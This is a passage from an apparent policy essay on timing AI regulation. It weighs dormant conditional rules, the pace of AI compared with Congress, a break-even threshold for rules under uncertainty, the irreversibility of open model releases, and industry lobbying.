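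The cases suggest that dormant rules are also weak because they have no beneficiaries to defend them. Connecticut and Maine passed laws on labels for genetically modified food that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, and Congress pre-empted them before that happened. President Biden's reporting duty was nearly dormant too, and it ended when his order did. A conditional rule would probably do better as part of a law that already does something useful.

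### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes faster than the other technologies did. In the nine months between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the California advisers' report, reasoning models improved greatly and agents began to carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI also warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Congress moves much more slowly. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. That month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a fairly weak measure on electricity costs as the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the elections. The EU took eight years to deal with gene editing, which is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. If an AI rule turns out to have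 the wrong target, somebody other than Congress will need the power to fix it.

The stakes may also be much higher, which changes the break-even point. If a bad rule does L times as much harm as a good rule does good, the rule is worth passing when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is the two-thirds above when L is 2, but only about 9% when L is 0.1. Someone who thinks that a good rule could prevent a catastrophe, while a bad one would only waste money, should accept a fairly small chance of being right. Ball fears that a bad rule could help cause a terrible and lasting concentration of power, so for him L is large. I suspect that differences over L explain more of the disagreement than differences over how likely a particular rule is to work.

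Some choices about AI may also be impossible to reverse. Food companies could recall products containing StarLink corn, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. A government can lift a restriction on releasing a model, which favors caution about the most dangerous ones, provided the restriction really is temporary. Ball's worry still applies, because if the restriction helped a few companies grow very powerful, their power might be just as hard to undo.

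Finally, the AI industry was rich before most voters took an interest in it. Unlike the internet companies of 1996, AI companies and their investors were spending heavily on elections before Congress had passed a general AI law. A rule made before the public pays attention is therefore no longer early in Callander's sense, and regulators have started behind the industry in the race he describes.

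One of Callander's remedies is to keep the industry from acting as a single political bloc, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those that employ many people and have a sympathetic public image. AI companies have partly divided without such a law, since the two networks of political committees they help to fund fought each other over regulation in the 2026 primaries. Callander expects rivals who lobby against each other to reveal information about the technology that they would otherwise keep private. That is plausible, but companies that disagree about testing or pre-emption could still unite against a rule that was expensive for all of them.
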